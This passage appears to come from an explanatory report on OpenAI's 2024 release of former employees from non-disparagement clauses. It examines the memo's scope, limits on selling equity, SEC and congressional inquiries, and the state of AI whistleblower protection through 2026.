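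Markov's declaration is useful as an employee's account of what Altman told staff. Markov seems to have relied on the published signature for his claim about what Altman knew, and that signature is open to the doubts already described. His interests were mixed, since he worked for a competitor but told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegations about Altman. The judge later refused to accept the former employees' brief, saying it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues before her. The published quotations accuse Altman and do not mention Kwon.

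Two watchdog groups, the Tech Oversight Project and the Midas Project, returned to the agreements in June 2025 in *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a long collection of criticisms of the company. The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), lists restrictive agreements and threats to vested equity among the findings and reports more than 200 sources. Nolan (2025) describes the material as legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts. The collection makes the evidence easier to find, but where it draws on existing press coverage, it does not independently confirm that coverage. One of its four main headings is "CEO Integrity", and none is about the legal department.

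Musk's case went to trial in 2026, and witnesses testified about Altman's honesty. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had lied to her about the safety standards for a new model. Her testimony may affect how far one trusts Altman's denial, but it was about a different matter, and about Altman's conduct rather than Kwon's. Press coverage of the trial does not appear to have revealed who drafted the non-disparagement clause or who approved the emails to departing staff.

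## Whether releasing former employees settled the matter

On 23 May 2024, the day after Vox published the leaked documents, OpenAI wrote to its former employees and gave up most of the power the general release had given it over them. Andrew Carr, who had left in 2021, posted the full memo on X with the comment "I guess that settles that", according to BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees*. He was mostly right about the non-disparagement clause, but the memo did not address OpenAI's other ways of discouraging former staff from speaking.

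### The terms of the memo

OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the release. The spokesperson's promise of 17 May had covered only people who refused to sign. The memo also protected people who had signed, whose units OpenAI could have tried to recover under paragraph 11 of the release if they later broke its terms. Bloomberg, which reviewed the memo, took it to mean that nobody would lose vested equity for speaking out.

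OpenAI also gave up the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms (non-solicitation is a promise not to lure away a company's staff or business contacts). The wording seems to have varied from person to person. Former employees quoted their emails in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. In one, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". In another, it released the recipient from only those two provisions. The first email covers the whole agreement but states only an intention, which could change.

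Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, also noticed that the release she had signed could be changed only by a document both sides signed. An email from OpenAI did not meet that requirement. She was right to call the email's legal status unclear, but the practical risk was probably small, because an arbitrator would be unlikely to favour a company that had told former staff they were free to speak and then pursued one of them for speaking.

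In a promise quoted by Quartz, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its "standard departure paperwork" for people who had not yet left. Because the promise covered only standard paperwork, the company could still negotiate such a clause with an individual, such as a senior executive leaving on special terms.

The memo stated one exception, for agreements in which the non-disparagement promise was mutual. The exception is reasonable in that someone who obtained a promise from the company probably bargained for it, perhaps with a lawyer, and may want to keep it. But the people with enough leverage to get such a promise are mostly senior, and they often know the most about how the company made its decisions. OpenAI did not name the people the exception covered. Piper wrote in the *Canaries* thread that they included Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, the rival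 company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, guessed that they were the original Anthropic group and perhaps a handful of other senior people.

### Who received it

OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that it was releasing "a majority" of past employees, a vaguer description than the memo's, which had made only one exception. The *Canaries* post, published soon afterwards, doubted that the release had gone far. It compiled a list of former staff and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed exit agreements, but only five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. The post was especially concerned about people who had moved into government AI institutes or safety-testing groups, where a secret promise not to criticise OpenAI would be a serious conflict of interest.

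Piper answered them in the comments. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not reliably receive it, but in every case she knew of they could get a release by writing to OpenAI's human resources. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the memo went out, and all later told her that OpenAI had released them. She saw nothing they had in common that would have let the company single them out.

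That small group is better evidence than the five public confirmations, because Piper was in touch with its members before anyone knew who would be released. If OpenAI had released a random half of its former staff, the chance that all six of her contacts were included would be about 1.6%. If it had released 80%, the chance would be about 26%. It is therefore very unlikely that OpenAI released only half of its former staff or fewer, but it could still have missed a sizeable minority. Piper also thought that anyone left out would probably have contacted her anonymously, and no one had.

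There were also ordinary reasons for keeping quiet. The former employee who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received a release email and wanted to say so, then realised they were still barred from revealing that the agreement had existed. They asked OpenAI for permission and received it, but others may not have asked. Hilton confirmed his own release and believed he was in the same position as most former staff. He suggested that many people did not want their names attached to a controversy. Barnes also confirmed her release, with the reservation about its legal status.

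One commenter replied that it was still surprising that people in policy and testing jobs had stayed silent, since they had the most to gain from clearing up any doubt. This is a fair point about their duty to disclose conflicts of interest, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI had held back their releases.

### What former staff still could not say

Non-disparagement and confidentiality duties overlap, but the memo released former employees only from the first. A former researcher could then call OpenAI's published safety policy feeble, because that disparages the company without revealing anything confidential. The researcher still could not disclose an unannounced safety test, even to praise it.

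For most safety criticism, confidentiality matters more than non-disparagement. Barnes observed that confidentiality agreements already prohibited any criticism based on what someone had seen inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause made a difference only to criticism based on public information. How long a test lasted, what it found and who overruled the result are usually internal facts. Employees who refused to sign the release, as Kokotajlo did, still had to keep such facts confidential.

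An AI company needs some duty of confidentiality to protect its trade secrets and security arrangements, but it is hard to decide how far that duty should extend. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. The company alleged that they had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company denies, according to Huo (2026) in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

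### Control over selling

In the memo, OpenAI promised not to cancel units, but it did not guarantee that anyone could sell them. It had already threatened to exclude one departing employee from tender offers, and the memo's stated terms did not limit the company's powers over sales and buy-outs under the Aestas agreement.

In June 2024, after the reports about clawbacks, current and former employees told CNBC they were increasingly worried about being able to sell their equity. CNBC found that the rules let OpenAI decide who could join a sale. That month the company changed its policy to let current and former employees take part equally in its annual tender offers, according to a November article on the next sale (CNBC, 2024). Earlier offerings had also penalised former employees who joined competitors, according to Goldman's *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (2024).

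That sale, to the Japanese investor SoftBank, treated current and former employees equally only up to a point. About 400 of them could each sell up to $10 million of vested stock at $210 a share. If they offered more than SoftBank wanted, current employees came first and could still sell the full $10 million, while OpenAI's rules guaranteed former employees only $2 million. Goldman's source put the eligible stock at $2 billion and SoftBank's limit at $1.6 billion. If everyone had tried to sell the maximum, former employees would have been left with all $400 million of the unsold stock.

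So former employees did not take part on equal terms in the ordinary sense. But the preference for current staff applied to all former employees, whether they had praised OpenAI, criticised it or said nothing, and a company may have ordinary reasons to favour the people who still work for it. This is much less worrying than letting managers exclude a particular critic. Clark (2025) reports in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that former staff were also among the sellers in a planned $6 billion sale the following year.

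OpenAI also kept control of other transfers of equity. Barnes wrote that the company had not let her donate her equity or give it to a colleague, so in 2021 she made a binding pledge to give away 80% of it. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) reports that current and former staff later waited roughly 18 months for a promised donation round, which opened in November 2025. The delay affected current employees too, so it does not look like retaliation.

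Forced buy-outs are harder to assess, because OpenAI could have used that power without breaking the promise in the memo and may since have replaced the Aestas terms as its corporate structure changed. The cost of being bought out early has grown. OpenAI was valued at $157 billion at the time of the SoftBank sale, and CTech reports a 2026 tender offer, with OpenAI itself as the buyer, at a valuation of $852 billion. A stock market listing would remove most of the company's control over share sales. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, though it was reportedly considering a delay.

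### Regulators and Congress

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the memo, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also said that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because it protects people who report lawbreaking, as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains. Many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. OpenAI's memo could not have resolved this complaint, even if every former employee had received it.

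OpenAI then faced a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair, sent on behalf of "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers, that mentions their recent formal complaint. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from a whistleblower law firm, called OpenAI's contracts illegal and said they kept employees from raising concerns with federal regulators.

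The published general release supports only some of the whistleblowers' allegations. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, but paragraph 5 of the release preserved the right to give information to government agencies. The same paragraph took away the right to collect money, which supports their allegation that employees had to give up the financial rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. Their allegation that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities may rest on other employment contracts. The SEC does not appear to have announced a case against OpenAI over the agreements.

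Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July asking him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, according to the copy from Senator Schatz's office. They also asked whether OpenAI would remove any other provision it could use to penalise employees who raised concerns in public, for example by excluding them from tender offers.

Kwon's reply of 31 July answered the first question fairly directly by pledging to enforce only mutual agreements, as NDTV reported. On the second, he only repeated that OpenAI had not cancelled vested equity and would not, and added that it had updated its documents to match. He did not say whether OpenAI could still exclude a critic from a sale. The omission is strange because the June policy change would have given him a good answer. He may have been reluctant to turn a company policy into a commitment to Congress, but former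 employees who feared exclusion had reason to want that commitment.

Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who had long campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements, asked on 1 August for the revised contracts. He also asked how often employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. A week later the Democrats Warren and Trahan (2024) requested copies of the May memo and a follow-up message OpenAI had sent in July. They summarised Kwon's letter as saying that the company had voided the provisions for all current and former employees, but did not mention the mutual exception.

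Warren and Trahan also asked which document would prevail if OpenAI's employee handbook conflicted with its contracts. Kwon had told the senators that the handbook allowed staff to report to any government agency, but that would be of limited comfort to someone whose contract contained a stricter rule. He had also told them that the company opened an anonymous hotline in March 2024. By his own account, the team caught the problem about a month later, so OpenAI was inviting concerns from current employees while its exit form restricted what they could say after leaving.

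In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect workers who report serious dangers from AI even if the company has broken no law. The bill would address the main complaint in the *Right to Warn* letter more directly than any company memo could. But in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen its AI whistleblower proposals, and there is no sign that Congress has passed the bill since.

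Existing law also gives little help to someone who takes concerns to a private safety group. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, wrote on X after the October dismissals that California protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups. That position is defensible for trade secrets, but it leaves employees dependent on regulators who may not understand the risk or have any power to act on it.

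### How good the remedy was

The favourable view is that OpenAI's reversal was unusually broad. The company wrote to former employees individually, asked for nothing in return and dropped the clause for past as well as future signatories. Former employees have since criticised the company openly. Markov, for example, accused Altman of dishonesty while still holding OpenAI equity. A signatory who did that under the old release could have faced a claim for the return of their units.

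Critics reply that OpenAI acted only after it was caught. Sayidali and colleagues write that it "backed down in the face of media coverage", and the timing supports them because the memo came six days after Piper's first article. Altman and Kwon said a revision was already under way, but it does not seem to have covered people who had left.

The critics are probably right about why the release came when it did, but it was no less valuable to the people who received it. The critics' stronger objection is about tender offers, where OpenAI replaced a threat with a policy it could change again. Former employees would have been safer with a contractual right to join each sale and a written promise that nothing they said in public could affect their right to take part.
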